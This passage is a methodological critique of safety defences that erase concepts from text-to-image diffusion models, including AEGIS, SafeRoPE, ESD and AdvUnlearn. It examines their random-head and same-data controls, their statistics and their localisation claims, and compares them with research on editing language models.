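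One is that a head's outputs for different prompts usually have something in common. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 every prompt begins with the same start marker, and the text encoder gives this marker the same vector each time. Any attention that a cross-attention head pays to the marker therefore adds a similar component to its output for every prompt. Suppose the outputs for a harmless prompt and for the anchor share a component of length $s$, while the rest of each has length 1 and points in an unrelated direction. Their cosine is then

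$$\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}$$

which reaches 0.01 when $s$ is about 0.1. A shared component only a tenth as long as the rest would be enough to open the gate completely.

Choosing self-attention heads at random could be worse. The regression for visual synonym prompts selected mainly deep cross-attention layers, but a random draw from all attention heads would include many self-attention heads, which do not take the prompt as input. The team's pseudocode computes the anchor's output from the same queries as the picture in progress. If the code follows this literally, a self-attention head produces the same vector for the prompt and the anchor, so their cosine is 1. With the nudity setting of $\alpha = 6$, the push then turns $v$ into $v - 6v = -5v$, whatever the prompt. The pseudocode also allows stored anchor vectors from an earlier run, which would make the match less exact. Zhang and colleagues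 note that self-attention in a U-Net mainly handles spatial relationships and visual detail, so reversing and amplifying its output should damage almost any picture.

The collapse suggests that the gate opened for at least some harmless captions. The team computed the CLIP score and FID on harmless captions from MS-COCO, and if the gate had stayed closed for all of them, the images would have been identical to those of the undefended model.

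Suppose there are 20 selected heads and 20 random ones, all with outputs of length 1. A harmless prompt opens the gate in 2 of the selected heads and 19 of the random ones. At $\alpha = 6$, the total movement is 12 in the selected heads and 114 in the random heads. The random heads would do more damage even if both sets were equally important to the picture.

Huang and colleagues could reply that selection is meant to produce this difference. A gate needs heads in which resemblance to the anchor separates unsafe prompts from harmless ones, and their regression finds such heads. But their broader claim is that these heads inject the unsafe content into the picture, and a head could detect nudity well without introducing it.

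Utility might also be good because the model can do without the selected heads, even if they are poor detectors. Pushing them hard would then leave most harmless pictures intact even when the gate opened, while a random draw would probably include a few heads that are essential for every picture.

### A fairer random control

A random control can distinguish these possibilities only if it differs from the original in as little as possible. Four conditions seem especially important.

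| Condition | Why it matters | What Huang and colleagues report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength retuned for the random heads | Settings that suit the selected heads may be far too strong elsewhere | Trials of different settings for their own method, but one result per concept for random heads |
| Equal size of change | A larger change does more damage wherever it occurs | No measurement of how far either set of heads moved |
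| Heads from the same layers | Some layers matter more to the picture than others | Only that they chose the heads randomly |
| Several draws, with their spread | One draw may be unusually harmful or harmless | One set of figures per concept, with no number of draws and no spread |

Retuning would mean lowering $\alpha$ or raising $\beta$ for the random heads until the pictures recover, then checking how many are unsafe. Huang and colleagues plotted safety against image quality for their own method at many settings. Plotting the same curve for random heads would be much more informative than a single point. If random heads could reach an unsafe-image rate of 0.03 at an FID of 69, none of the safety gain could be credited to the selection. The case for selection would be strong if every setting that preserved the pictures also left most of the nudity in them.

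The size of the change is easy to compute, because the direction $\hat a$ has length 1 and each head therefore moves by exactly $\alpha\,\omega\,\lVert v\rVert$. Adding this up over all treated heads $m$ and denoising steps $t$ gives

$$\Delta = \sum_{t}\sum_{m} \alpha\,\omega_{m,t}\,\lVert v_{m,t}\rVert$$

The claim being tested determines which prompts researchers should use to match $\Delta$ between the selected and random heads. To test whether the selected heads work better with the gate, researchers should match $\Delta$ on unsafe prompts and let it differ on harmless ones, since the gate is meant to spare harmless prompts. To test whether the selected heads carry the unsafe content, researchers should fix the gate at the same value for both sets, so that only the location differs.

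Another useful test would use the selected heads to detect when to intervene, but steer random heads in the same layers. If this worked as well as AEGIS, the selected heads would be valuable for detection but no better than random heads for steering.

AEGIS selects layers first and heads second, so the random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones. Drawing them from the whole model would test both stages at once. If those heads failed, it might be because they were in early layers or self-attention layers, and a much simpler rule such as "use deep cross-attention layers" might have worked as well as the regression. The random set should also exclude the selected heads, since few layers are retained and the two sets could otherwise overlap heavily.

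The particular random draw, or the layers it happens to hit, may make a large difference. The violence setting uses a weaker push than the nudity setting and only slightly more heads, yet its random control has an FID of 548.7, more than twice that of the nudity control. The two concepts' different anchors could also explain the gap, but testing several draws would show how much results vary by chance.

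A modest number of random draws is enough. If the selected heads were no better than a random set, they would beat a single draw half the time, but they would beat all of 20 independent draws only one time in 21, or about 5%. Each draw requires generating new images for the safety and utility tests but no training.

### Random rotations that leave the pictures intact

SafeRoPE (Yang et al., CVPR 2026) includes a random control that avoids the collapse. It shares three authors with AEGIS.

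The method builds on rotary positional embedding, or RoPE, which FLUX.1 uses to represent where a token is. Before the model compares queries with keys, it rotates each by angles that depend on the token's position, so the result depends on the relative positions of the two tokens. Image tokens have positions on a grid, while all text tokens share position zero.

Yang and colleagues noticed that even random changes to the text positions worked as a rough defence. In their sample pictures, these changes suppressed nudity and violence and left simple harmless scenes largely intact, although pictures containing long passages of lettering came out worse. Random changes to the image positions severely damaged the pictures, so the effect depended heavily on where the changes were made.

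SafeRoPE replaces these crude changes with trained rotations inside the heads that the team identified as safety-critical. Let $U$ be a matrix whose columns are the dominant unsafe directions of one head. The risk score $s$ of a query $q$ is the share of its squared length that lies along those directions, and it controls how far the query turns:

$$s(q) = \frac{\lVert U^\top q\rVert^2}{\lVert q\rVert^2}, \qquad \tilde q = U\exp\big(s(q)\,A\big)\,U^\top q + (I - UU^\top)\,q$$

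The method treats keys the same way. The small matrix $A$ holds the trained parameters, and it is skew-symmetric, which guarantees that the exponential is a rotation. The first term rotates the part of the query that lies along the unsafe directions, and the second leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if $A$ describes a quarter turn, the method rotates the unsafe part of a query with a risk score of 0.8 by 72 degrees and leaves a query with a score of 0 unchanged.

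The rotations are trained to change the model's predictions as much as possible on prompts from Unsafe-1K and as little as possible on ordinary captioned photographs.

The control, called Rand, uses random rotations instead of trained ones. Pictures from harmless captions stayed about as good as before. The CLIP score was 31.3 with and without the random rotations, and the FID improved slightly, from 76.8 to 75.6. The VQA score, which uses another model to measure how well a picture matches its caption, fell from 87.5 to 86.5.

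The random rotations reproduce about 15% of SafeRoPE's gain for nudity on Unsafe-1K. This share is the drop from the undefended rate to the random rate, divided by the drop from the undefended rate to the trained rate, or $(38.8 - 35.2)/(38.8 - 15.4)$. The comparison makes sense because the model still works on harmless prompts. The rates in the table are percentages of pictures that still show the concept, from Yang and colleagues' tests on FLUX.1-dev.

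| Concept and prompts | Undefended | Random rotations | Trained rotations | Share of the drop from random rotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity, Unsafe-1K | 38.8 | 35.2 | 15.4 | 15% |
| Nudity, I2P | 10.3 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 42% |
| Pikachu | 62.4 | 26.4 | 13.3 | 73% |
| Blood | 68.1 | 26.0 | 15.5 | 80% |
| Van Gogh style | 76.7 | 24.6 | 19.2 | 91% |

For Van Gogh's style, training the rotations added very little. The team used 99 prompts. If they generated one picture per prompt, the trained rotations would be ahead by about five pictures, which could easily be chance. For nudity on Unsafe-1K, random rotations barely helped, and nearly all of the gain came with training. The control therefore had opposite results for the two concepts, and a developer who had tested only one could have drawn a misleading general conclusion.

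Part of the variation may come from measurement. The nudity rates are based on NudeNet, which detects body parts, while the other three are based on CLIP's score for how closely a picture matches the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the concept. A loss of style or detail might lower a CLIP-based rate more easily than one based on NudeNet.

False safety is also still possible in a narrower form. SafeRoPE's rotations grow with the risk score. If the random rotations do too, they could spoil pictures from Van Gogh prompts while leaving pictures from ordinary captions alone. The utility scores wouldn't reflect this damage because they come from harmless captions. Checking the quality of the Van Gogh pictures would show whether it occurred.

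The random rotations probably do less damage than AEGIS's random push because a rotation cannot lengthen a vector, whereas the push can make a head's output several times as long. In addition, SafeRoPE changes only queries and keys, which determine how much attention each token receives, so the head's output remains a weighted average of its usual values, even if the weights are wrong.

### Randomising where and randomising how

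The two random controls test different things. An intervention applies an operation, such as a push or a rotation, at a place, such as a set of heads. Huang and colleagues randomised the place and kept the same rule for the push. Yang and colleagues randomised the operation, to check, they say, the value of their trained rotations. Their control therefore cannot show whether the safety-critical heads were the right ones.

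The random baseline, Rand, may also have rotated different heads from SafeRoPE. SafeRoPE finds unsafe directions and critical heads for a given concept, so random rotations in those heads should affect harmless pictures slightly differently for each concept. Yet Rand's CLIP score, VQA score and FID are identical across all four concepts. This suggests that the team measured one set of random rotations and reused the scores, and they do not specify which heads it covered.

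Yang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of heads matters. They applied random rotations, scaled by the risk score, to different groups of heads and compared the pictures. Disturbing all heads degraded image quality, and they concluded that it is necessary to select only the safety-critical ones. Their evidence consists of sample pictures, without rates or utility scores. The damage could also come from the number of heads disturbed rather than from which ones they are. A better comparison would use an equal number of heads that failed the selection test.

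The team also counted how many heads assign high risk scores to tokens from explicit and safe prompts, and found a sharper separation among the safety-critical heads than among all heads. Like the AEGIS measurement, this shows only how the heads respond to prompts. It is also partly circular, because the team used the same score and the same threshold of 0.7 to select heads that separate unsafe from safe prompts.

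Crossing the two choices gives four possible experiments.

| | Designed operation | Random operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected heads | AEGIS; SafeRoPE | SafeRoPE's Rand, if it kept the selected heads |
| Other heads | AEGIS's steering control, with random heads | SafeRoPE's comparison of head groups, with all heads |

AEGIS lacks an experiment that pushes each selected head just as far but in a random direction. If nudity still disappeared and harmless pictures were preserved, the anchor's direction would not matter, and disturbing those heads at the right moment would be enough.

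Experiments can also compare high-ranked components with lower-ranked ones, as Zhang and colleagues did when they blocked attention to the word "nude" in different groups of heads. This contrast is larger than one with random heads, because a random set usually includes some sensitive heads. The intervention can also differ in strength between the groups. Heads are ranked by how much attention the word receives in them, so blocking it in a sensitive head removes more attention by definition. This is consistent with the claim that these heads carry most of the word's influence, but it leaves open whether removing the same total amount of attention from many less sensitive heads would work equally well.

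The SafeRoPE team did not train rotations in other heads for comparison. The trained rotations, unlike the random ones, learned from unsafe examples, so the training data could also explain why they work better. The team trained and tested on prompts from Unsafe-1K without describing a separate test split, so familiar prompts could account for some of the large advantage of training there. On I2P, which the team did not use for training, the random rotations reproduced 42% of a much smaller drop, or about 12 of 28 pictures. Training rotations on the same prompts in an equal number of randomly chosen heads would test whether the choice of heads matters when the data is the same.

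## Do the extra unsafe examples explain the gain?

A random-component control keeps the data and changes the heads, while a same-data control gives the same kind of examples to a defence that works differently. Huang and colleagues ran the same-data control by giving visual synonym prompts to three rival defences, ESD, AdvUnlearn and ConceptPrune. On nudity, two of the three then let through fewer unsafe images than AEGIS.

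### How the three rivals work

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, needs only the name of the unwanted concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, keep a frozen copy $D$ of the original denoiser and train a second copy $D'$. At each update the frozen copy predicts the noise in a half-finished picture twice, once with the concept's name $c$ as the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The difference between the two predictions is the influence of the name, and the training target reverses it:

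$$D'(z_t, c, t)\;\longrightarrow\; D(z_t, \varnothing, t) - \eta\,\big[D(z_t, c, t) - D(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big]$$

With $\eta = 1$, a name that used to move the prediction two units in one direction now moves it two units the other way. Training takes 1,000 updates, each on a single picture. For nudity, ESD trains all layers except cross-attention, to remove the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. ESD is still a common baseline, for example in *FlowErase-RL* (2026).

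*CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD, which learns from a concept's name, for targeting one concept and ignoring related ones. Visual synonym prompts are an extreme case because they avoid the concept's name and anything close to it in meaning.

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvUnlearn, which builds on ESD. Before each update, AdvUnlearn searches for a prefix that makes the current model produce the erased concept, then trains the model against the prefixed prompt. It also uses 243 harmless prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by an everyday object, and penalises any change in the model's predictions on them. The final version changes the text encoder but not the denoiser.

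*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) deletes weights and involves no training. It runs the model on pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked man" and "a photo of a man", and scores each weight in the feedforward layers by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals that reach it. For nudity, it sets a weight to zero if the weight's score on the "naked" prompts is in the top 1% of its row and exceeds its score on the plain prompts. ConceptPrune is therefore a localisation method, like AEGIS.

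### What the prompts did for the rivals

The table gives unsafe-image rates on visual synonym prompts, in per cent, with the utility scores for each version.

| Defence | Nudity, unsafe | CLIP | FID | Violence, unsafe | CLIP | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 79.78 | 30.58 | 69.41 | 29.75 | 30.57 | 68.91 |
| ESD with visual synonyms | 0.00 | 29.56 | 70.45 | 0.00 | 29.56 | 70.45 |
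| AdvUnlearn | 17.00 | 28.80 | 77.37 | 23.00 | 29.56 | 78.39 |
| AdvUnlearn with visual synonyms | 0.00 | 29.59 | 70.24 | 6.74 | 29.85 | 82.87 |
| ConceptPrune | 11.24 | 30.63 | 72.25 | – | – | – |
| ConceptPrune with visual synonyms | 6.74 | 29.85 | 82.87 | – | – | – |
| AEGIS | 3.37 | 30.21 | 68.99 | 0.00 | 30.66 | 66.70 |

Without the extra prompts, ESD trailed AEGIS by 76 percentage points on nudity and AdvUnlearn trailed it by almost 14. These gaps disappeared once the two methods were trained on visual synonyms. On the unsafe-image rate, this strongly supports the data explanation, because both methods reached zero without selecting attention heads. ConceptPrune improved less, going from ten unsafe images to six, which cut AEGIS's lead over it from seven images to three.

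The three violence results for retrained AdvUnlearn (6.74, 29.85 and 82.87) are identical to the three nudity results for ConceptPrune with visual synonyms. A rate of 6.74% corresponds to 6 of the 89 nudity prompts, but it is impossible with the 121 violence prompts, where 8 images would give 6.61% and 9 would give 7.44%. The figures therefore probably belong to ConceptPrune's nudity results, and the violence figures for retrained AdvUnlearn are best left out of the comparison. Retrained ESD also has the same CLIP score and FID for both concepts, which would make sense if the team trained one model against both, but they do not specify whether they did.

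### How much are three images worth?

With 89 prompts, each unsafe image adds 1.12 percentage points, so AEGIS's 3.37% is three images. If the 89 prompts were a random sample of all such prompts, the exact 95% confidence interval for AEGIS's true rate would run from 0.7% to 9.5%. For a defence with no unsafe images, the upper limit is the rate $p$ at which a clean result would still occur 2.5% of the time:

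$$(1-p)^{89} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/89} \approx 0.041$$

The interval for retrained ESD and AdvUnlearn is thus 0% to 4.1%, which includes AEGIS's 3.37%.

Since all the defences were tested on the same prompts, they can also be compared prompt by prompt. AEGIS and retrained ESD gave different results on three prompts, and AEGIS did worse on all three. If the two were equally good, each of these prompts would be as likely to favour one as the other, and all three would favour the same defence one time in four. The three-image gap between AEGIS and the improved ConceptPrune is no stronger as evidence. Depending on how many prompts defeated both, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between 25% and 51% of the time.

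ESD's drop from 71 unsafe images to none is far too large to be chance, so the test can show that retraining closed a very large gap. But it can't rank the defences that ended up near zero. Distinguishing a true rate of 3% from one of 1%, with the usual 80% chance of success, would have required more than 750 prompts for each defence.

Retrained ESD and AEGIS could also reach similar unsafe-image rates through different changes inside the models. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between methods that guide a model away from a concept and methods that destroy its ability to produce the concept.

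### Does training on the prompts cost utility?

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that retraining brought ESD and AdvUnlearn close to zero. Their case for the mechanism then depends on utility. They argue that the rivals' gains "come at a clear utility cost", and conclude that training on visual synonyms without precise localisation can suppress too much. These are the changes on nudity:

| Defence | Change in CLIP score (higher is better) | Change in FID (lower is better) |
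| --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | −1.02 | +1.04 |
| AdvUnlearn | +0.79 | −7.13 |
| ConceptPrune | −0.78 | +10.62 |

Only ESD fits the conclusion. ConceptPrune lost a lot of image quality, but it is a localisation method, so a lack of localisation can't explain the loss. AdvUnlearn does not localise the concept, yet both of its scores improved. The team cites the losses of ESD and ConceptPrune but does not discuss AdvUnlearn's gains.

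AEGIS has the best utility scores of the methods that received the prompts. On nudity, its CLIP score is 0.64 points below the undefended model's 30.85, while retrained ESD and AdvUnlearn are about 1.3 points below. Its FID is better than theirs by 1.5 and 1.3 points, respectively. On violence, its lead over retrained ESD is larger, at 1.1 CLIP points and 3.8 FID points. These results are the best evidence in the experiment that AEGIS makes better use of the examples.

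The FID gap for nudity is probably too small to mean much. On violence, AEGIS has an FID of 66.70, almost two points better than the undefended model's 68.58, although a defence against gore has no obvious way of improving ordinary photographs. If FID can move by almost two points without an obvious cause, a lead of 1.3 or 1.5 could also be noise.

How the rival methods used the prompts may matter more than whether they localised anything. Huang and colleagues do not describe how they added the visual synonyms to each method. If they put each prompt where ESD expects the concept's name, ESD would reverse the influence of the whole prompt. Given "a woman in a skin-coloured suit on a beach", the model would learn to avoid the woman and the beach as well as the bare skin. Some loss of utility would be unsurprising, and the rate of 0.00% might partly reflect the model drawing fewer people.

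ConceptPrune could have a similar problem. Its original prompt pairs differ only in the word "naked", so the comparison isolates weights that respond to nudity. If the team compared visual synonyms with unrelated harmless prompts, the two sets would also differ in their people, places and photographic style, and ConceptPrune would delete weights for those features too. Closely matched pairs, like CASteer's, would suit both rivals better.

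Harmless examples are another possible cause. AEGIS uses 60 harmless prompts per concept to choose its heads, and AdvUnlearn uses 243 to preserve the model's normal behaviour. ESD has no such safeguard. Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of the harmless prompts by training the denoiser against adversarial prompts with and without them. Their FIDs come from 10,000 images and are not comparable with those for AEGIS.

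| Training against nudity | Success rate of a strong attack | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial prompts | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| The same with harmless prompts added | 64.79% | 19.88 |

The harmless prompts recovered about two thirds of the lost image quality but reduced safety by 21 percentage points. So ESD may have lost its CLIP point because it lacked harmless examples rather than localisation. A further control would be ESD with both the visual synonyms and the 60 harmless prompts. If it stayed near zero and recovered its CLIP score, AEGIS would lose most of its remaining advantage on nudity.

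AdvUnlearn's first result comes from a model that its developers trained and released, but the result with visual synonyms requires training a new one. The two models may differ in training length or settings as well as in data, so the new prompts may not fully explain either the fall in unsafe images or the rise in utility.

### Harmless lookalikes and other attacks

The hardest utility test for these defences is a harmless prompt that resembles an unsafe one. Huang and colleagues wrote a few such prompts, including a chef chopping tomatoes and a mannequin in beige underwear. In their sample pictures, the retrained rival models distort the scene, which supports their argument that those models learned to suppress too much.

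However, they used only five such prompts per concept, and they report CLIP scores only for the rivals without visual synonyms. AEGIS scored 35.32 on the nudity lookalikes, against 33.12 for the undefended model. A defence scoring higher than the model it protects suggests that an average over five prompts is not very stable. Scores for the retrained rivals on a few hundred lookalikes would be much more convincing and would address the argument about excessive suppression more directly than photograph captions do.

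The team also tested the retrained rivals only on visual synonym prompts, not on I2P, MMA-Diffusion or Ring-A-Bell. Before retraining, ESD's unsafe-image rates for nudity were 0.39 on I2P, 0.58 on MMA-Diffusion and 0.96 on Ring-A-Bell, compared with 0.02, 0.01 and 0.09 for AEGIS. If retrained ESD still failed on these three benchmarks, training on visual synonyms would have helped it only on similar prompts, and the wider protection of AEGIS would come from how it uses that data. If ESD's rates fell to the level of AEGIS, the data could explain the wider protection too.

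AdvUnlearn had low rates on all three sets (0.03, 0.08 and 0.01) without any visual synonyms, and it did better than AEGIS on Ring-A-Bell. Broad protection therefore doesn't require selecting heads.

### ESD may have started from a weak position

ESD's large improvement depends on its poor result before retraining, and other researchers found plain ESD much stronger. The best comparison is the MMA-Diffusion set, because *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2024) also ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted the same nine kinds of exposed body part with NudeNet.

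| Defence | Body parts found by Huang and colleagues | Body parts found by Nguyen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,876 | 1,941 |
| ESD | 1,225 | 279 |
| UCE | 596 | 971 |
| ConceptPrune | 49 | 98 |
| CAD | 97 | 62 |

UCE edits cross-attention weights so that the unsafe word maps to a neutral concept. The two teams' counts are within 4% of each other for the undefended model but differ by a factor of more than four for ESD, the largest disagreement in the table. Chavhan and colleagues also found ESD effective on this set, with 87.3% fewer nude images than the undefended model. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the share of nude images fell only from 73% to 58%.

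The cause is unclear. Huang and colleagues report using the same number of updates, learning rate and guidance strength as ESD's developers, but the teams might have erased different words, trained different layers or used different detector settings. Whatever the reason, a stronger version of plain ESD might have scored well below 79.78% on visual synonyms, which would reduce both AEGIS's original lead and the apparent benefit of the extra prompts.

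### AEGIS without the extra prompts

So far the comparison gives AEGIS's data to its rivals. The opposite experiment takes the visual synonyms away from AEGIS, choosing its heads from explicit prompts alone. Together, the two experiments form a two-by-two design, in which researchers vary the method and the data separately. These are the unsafe-image rates for nudity, rounded to whole percentages:

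| | Without visual synonyms | With visual synonyms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 80 | 0 |
| AEGIS | not reported | 3 |

Let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be ESD's rates without and with the visual synonyms, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ the rates for AEGIS. The main effect of the data is the average change from adding the prompts, and the main effect of the method is the average change from replacing ESD with AEGIS:

$$\text{data} = \frac{(e_1-e_0)+(a_1-a_0)}{2}, \qquad \text{method} = \frac{(a_0-e_0)+(a_1-e_1)}{2}$$

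The interaction measures how much the effect of the data depends on the method:

$$\text{interaction} = (a_1-a_0)-(e_1-e_0)$$

All three formulas contain $a_0$, the missing value. Two invented values for it lead to opposite conclusions.

| Invented rate for AEGIS without visual synonyms | Change in AEGIS from adding them | Main effect of data | Main effect of method | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
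| 5 | −2 | −41 | −36 | 78 |
| 60 | −57 | −68.5 | −8.5 | 23 |

If the missing rate were 5%, the visual synonyms would lower the rate by 80 points for ESD but only 2 for AEGIS, which would produce the large interaction. The two main effects would be misleading on their own, because the average effect of the synonyms, −41, describes neither method. A supporter of the mechanism claim could reasonably say that AEGIS achieves with ordinary unsafe prompts what ESD achieves only with visual synonyms.

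If the missing rate were 60%, AEGIS without visual synonyms would be only 20 points better than ESD, and adding them would lower the rate by another 57 points. The data would then explain most of AEGIS's success, and the method would mainly be a convenient way to use that data.

Huang and colleagues' theory predicts a fairly high value. They criticise earlier localisation methods for relying on explicit prompts, which they say may miss the pathways that visual synonyms activate. If AEGIS's heads are found using explicit prompts, it should have the same weakness, and its advantage would depend on the special prompts. A low value would undermine the criticism of earlier methods but strengthen the claim that both kinds of prompt pass through the same heads.

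The missing experiment would take little compute. The team had already fitted a layer regression to explicit prompts, and they report that their regressions converge within seconds. At 3.99 seconds per image, the 89 nudity prompts would take about six minutes and the 1,000 harmless captions a little over an hour. Retuning AEGIS for the new heads would multiply that time, but the image model would still not need training.

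Without visual synonyms, ESD had only a concept name, so retraining it with them changed both the number and the kind of examples it received. Adding a condition in which both methods get 60 explicit prompts would separate the two changes.

### Two rough substitutes for the missing result

ConceptPrune and CAD give some indication of what localisation can do without visual synonyms, because both locate nudity from explicit wording. ConceptPrune uses "naked" prompt pairs, and CAD uses the single word "naked". CAD, from Nguyen and colleagues, estimates which individual weights contribute to a concept and sets them to zero.

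Their rates on the visual synonym prompts for nudity, 0.11 and 0.12, correspond to 10 or 11 unsafe images, against 87 for the undefended model and 3 for AEGIS. Localisation from explicit prompts can evidently stop most disguised prompts too, and the extra data may account for only the drop from 10 or 11 images to 3. ConceptPrune also reports results with and without visual synonyms, and its change from 11% to 7% looks much more like the invented 5% case than the 60% one.

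These rates may not apply to AEGIS, because ConceptPrune and CAD delete weights permanently, while AEGIS steers heads during generation. A poor choice of weights could have very different consequences from a poor choice of heads.

The settings of the two substitutes are uncertain too. Huang and colleagues set ConceptPrune's "skill ratio" to 0.02, while its developers used a sparsity level of 1% for nudity and 2% for objects and artistic styles. If the two settings refer to the same quantity, they selected up to twice as many weights as the developers recommend. CAD's developers removed the top 0.075% of individual weights, but Huang and colleagues describe it as removing attention heads, so it is not entirely clear which version they tested.

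Explicit examples do not guarantee success, even for a localisation method. SAeUron, which suppresses internal features linked to an unsafe concept, still had a rate of 0.70 on the same prompts. Localisation is also not necessary for a moderately low rate, since AdvUnlearn reached 0.17 without visual synonyms. The substitutes make a low value for AEGIS plausible, but they can't replace a direct test.

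### What "the same data" has to include

Two methods given the same prompts can still differ in their opportunity to learn, and tuning is probably the most important difference here. The team tuned AEGIS but reports only one retrained version of ESD, with one combination of safety and utility. With fewer updates or a smaller $\eta$, retrained ESD might let through three images, as AEGIS does, and damage harmless pictures less. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of trial runs on separate prompts and then plot safety against utility for each.

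Such comparisons often use published settings instead. For example, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares its method with 15 others on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using official weights where available and the developers' settings otherwise. This is a sensible way to reproduce earlier work, but it is less suitable for a same-data control because settings that work for one concept name may not work for dozens of long prompts.

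AdvUnlearn's standard version needs 1,000 training iterations of 78.57 seconds each, or about 22 hours on one graphics card. AEGIS needs only a quick regression before use, but adds 0.88 seconds to every image. Ignoring the difference between the teams' graphics cards, AdvUnlearn's training takes as long as the total delay AEGIS would add to about 89,000 images. Extra training can't explain AEGIS's good results, but it could explain how some competing methods achieved similar results. A developer who needs to respond to a new kind of prompt within an hour might reasonably prefer AEGIS even if safety and utility were equal.

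The form of the examples also matters. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) describes newer erasure methods that learn from reference images as well as text. An image can show exactly what a defence should prevent, while a prompt such as "spilled red paint" may produce a gory scene from one random starting point and a harmless one from another. A prompt can also produce any number of training images, so two teams could each use 60 prompts while one trained on 60 images and the other on 60,000. A control should therefore also match the number of generated images.

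Some of the methods compared with AEGIS had more examples than it did. SDID, which shifts the model's internal representation away from a concept, learned its direction from 500 positive and 500 negative examples, yet it still had an unsafe-image rate of 0.73 on the visual synonyms for nudity. This rules out the simplest data explanation, that the method with the most examples wins. But AEGIS, unlike SDID, had examples of the disguised prompts that the team later used to test both methods.

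## With the data held fixed, does it matter where and how the model is changed?

Giving ESD the visual synonym prompts removed one difference between it and AEGIS, but the two defences still changed different parts of the model in different ways. A cleaner test keeps the examples and the training objective the same and varies one thing. For example, researchers could train layer 3 of a model on 60 unsafe prompts, then train layer 9 of a fresh copy on the same prompts. If one layer yields fewer unsafe images at equal utility, the prompts can't explain the difference, because both runs used them. AEGIS's random-head control was a test of this kind, although the random heads probably moved further than the selected ones. Researchers can also keep the layer fixed and compare different ways of changing it.

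### Where a model stores a fact and where an edit works

The main reason to doubt that localisation shows where to intervene comes from research on language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the common assumption that the best place to change a piece of knowledge is where the model stores it. The tests used 652 simple facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly.

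They located each fact with a method called causal tracing. The researcher runs the model on a normal prompt, such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in, and saves its activations. A second run adds random noise to the subject's name, so the model loses the answer. The researcher then copies saved activations from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. For a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and a true answer $o$, the tracing effect at layer $\ell$ is

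$$\frac{p(o \mid \tilde s, r, v_\ell) - p(o \mid \tilde s, r)}{p(o \mid s, r) - p(o \mid \tilde s, r)}$$

where $\tilde s$ is the noisy subject and $v_\ell$ stands for the saved activations around that layer. In the Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 with the normal prompt and 0.001 with the noisy one. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

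The team then edited the model to give a false answer $o^*$ and computed a rewrite score, which compares the probability $p'$ after the edit with the probability $p$ before it:

$$\frac{p'(o^* \mid s, r) - p(o^* \mid s, r)}{1 - p(o^* \mid s, r)}$$

A score of 1 means the edited model gives the false answer a probability of 100%. The main editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one layer, so the team could make the same edit at different layers and compare the results.

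Tracing did not predict where the edits would work. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages make the result look more striking than it is, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the study also tested three other editing methods and four other editing tasks. Across all of these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. One of the tasks, erasing a fact by making the true answer less likely, is the closest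 to what a safety defence does.

Tracing was most useful when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is almost what tracing measures. Even then, it added only about 3 points.

Many studies support a localisation claim by editing the part they found and showing that the model's behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues point out that this leaves three conditions untested:

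- Edits should work better where the localisation signal is stronger.
- Editing that part should be necessary for the change in behaviour.
- No other part should be a better place to edit.

A large drop in nudity after steering selected heads leaves the same conditions open.

The choice of layer mattered a great deal in the study, but causal tracing was a poor guide to that choice for short factual prompts in two language models. Knowing how to depict nudity is very different from knowing a fact, so image models need their own tests.

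### Why an edit can succeed in the wrong place

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and later layers work from that total. Suppose layer 4 of an image model adds 2 units in the direction of nudity and layer 9 adds none. An edit that makes layer 9 add −2 units removes the nudity by cancelling layer 4's contribution, so the edit's success doesn't show that layer 9 stored the concept.

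Hase and colleagues explain their results in a similar way, proposing that an edit in one layer can override information that has built up in others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also see a problem with this explanation, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters.

A concept can also be changed by editing a layer before the one where it forms. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, do this in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Earlier causal-tracing studies had located visual attributes in the encoder's first block, and the Diff-QuickFix method edits only that block. On 931 I2P prompts, Diff-QuickFix cut the unsafe-image rate from 24.81% to 7.09%, but the CLIP score on harmless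 captions fell from 0.310 to 0.273. Lee and colleagues suggest that nudity is more abstract than an object or a painting style, and that the encoder forms such concepts only in its later blocks.

Their own method, HiRM, still trains only the first block, but adjusts it until the last block's output for a nudity prompt moves to a chosen target. On the full I2P set, the unsafe-image rate fell from 17.8% to between 0.66% and 0.96%, depending on the target. If their account of nudity is right, HiRM works by editing a block in which the concept has not yet formed. This is possible because a change to the first block can alter the output of every later block.

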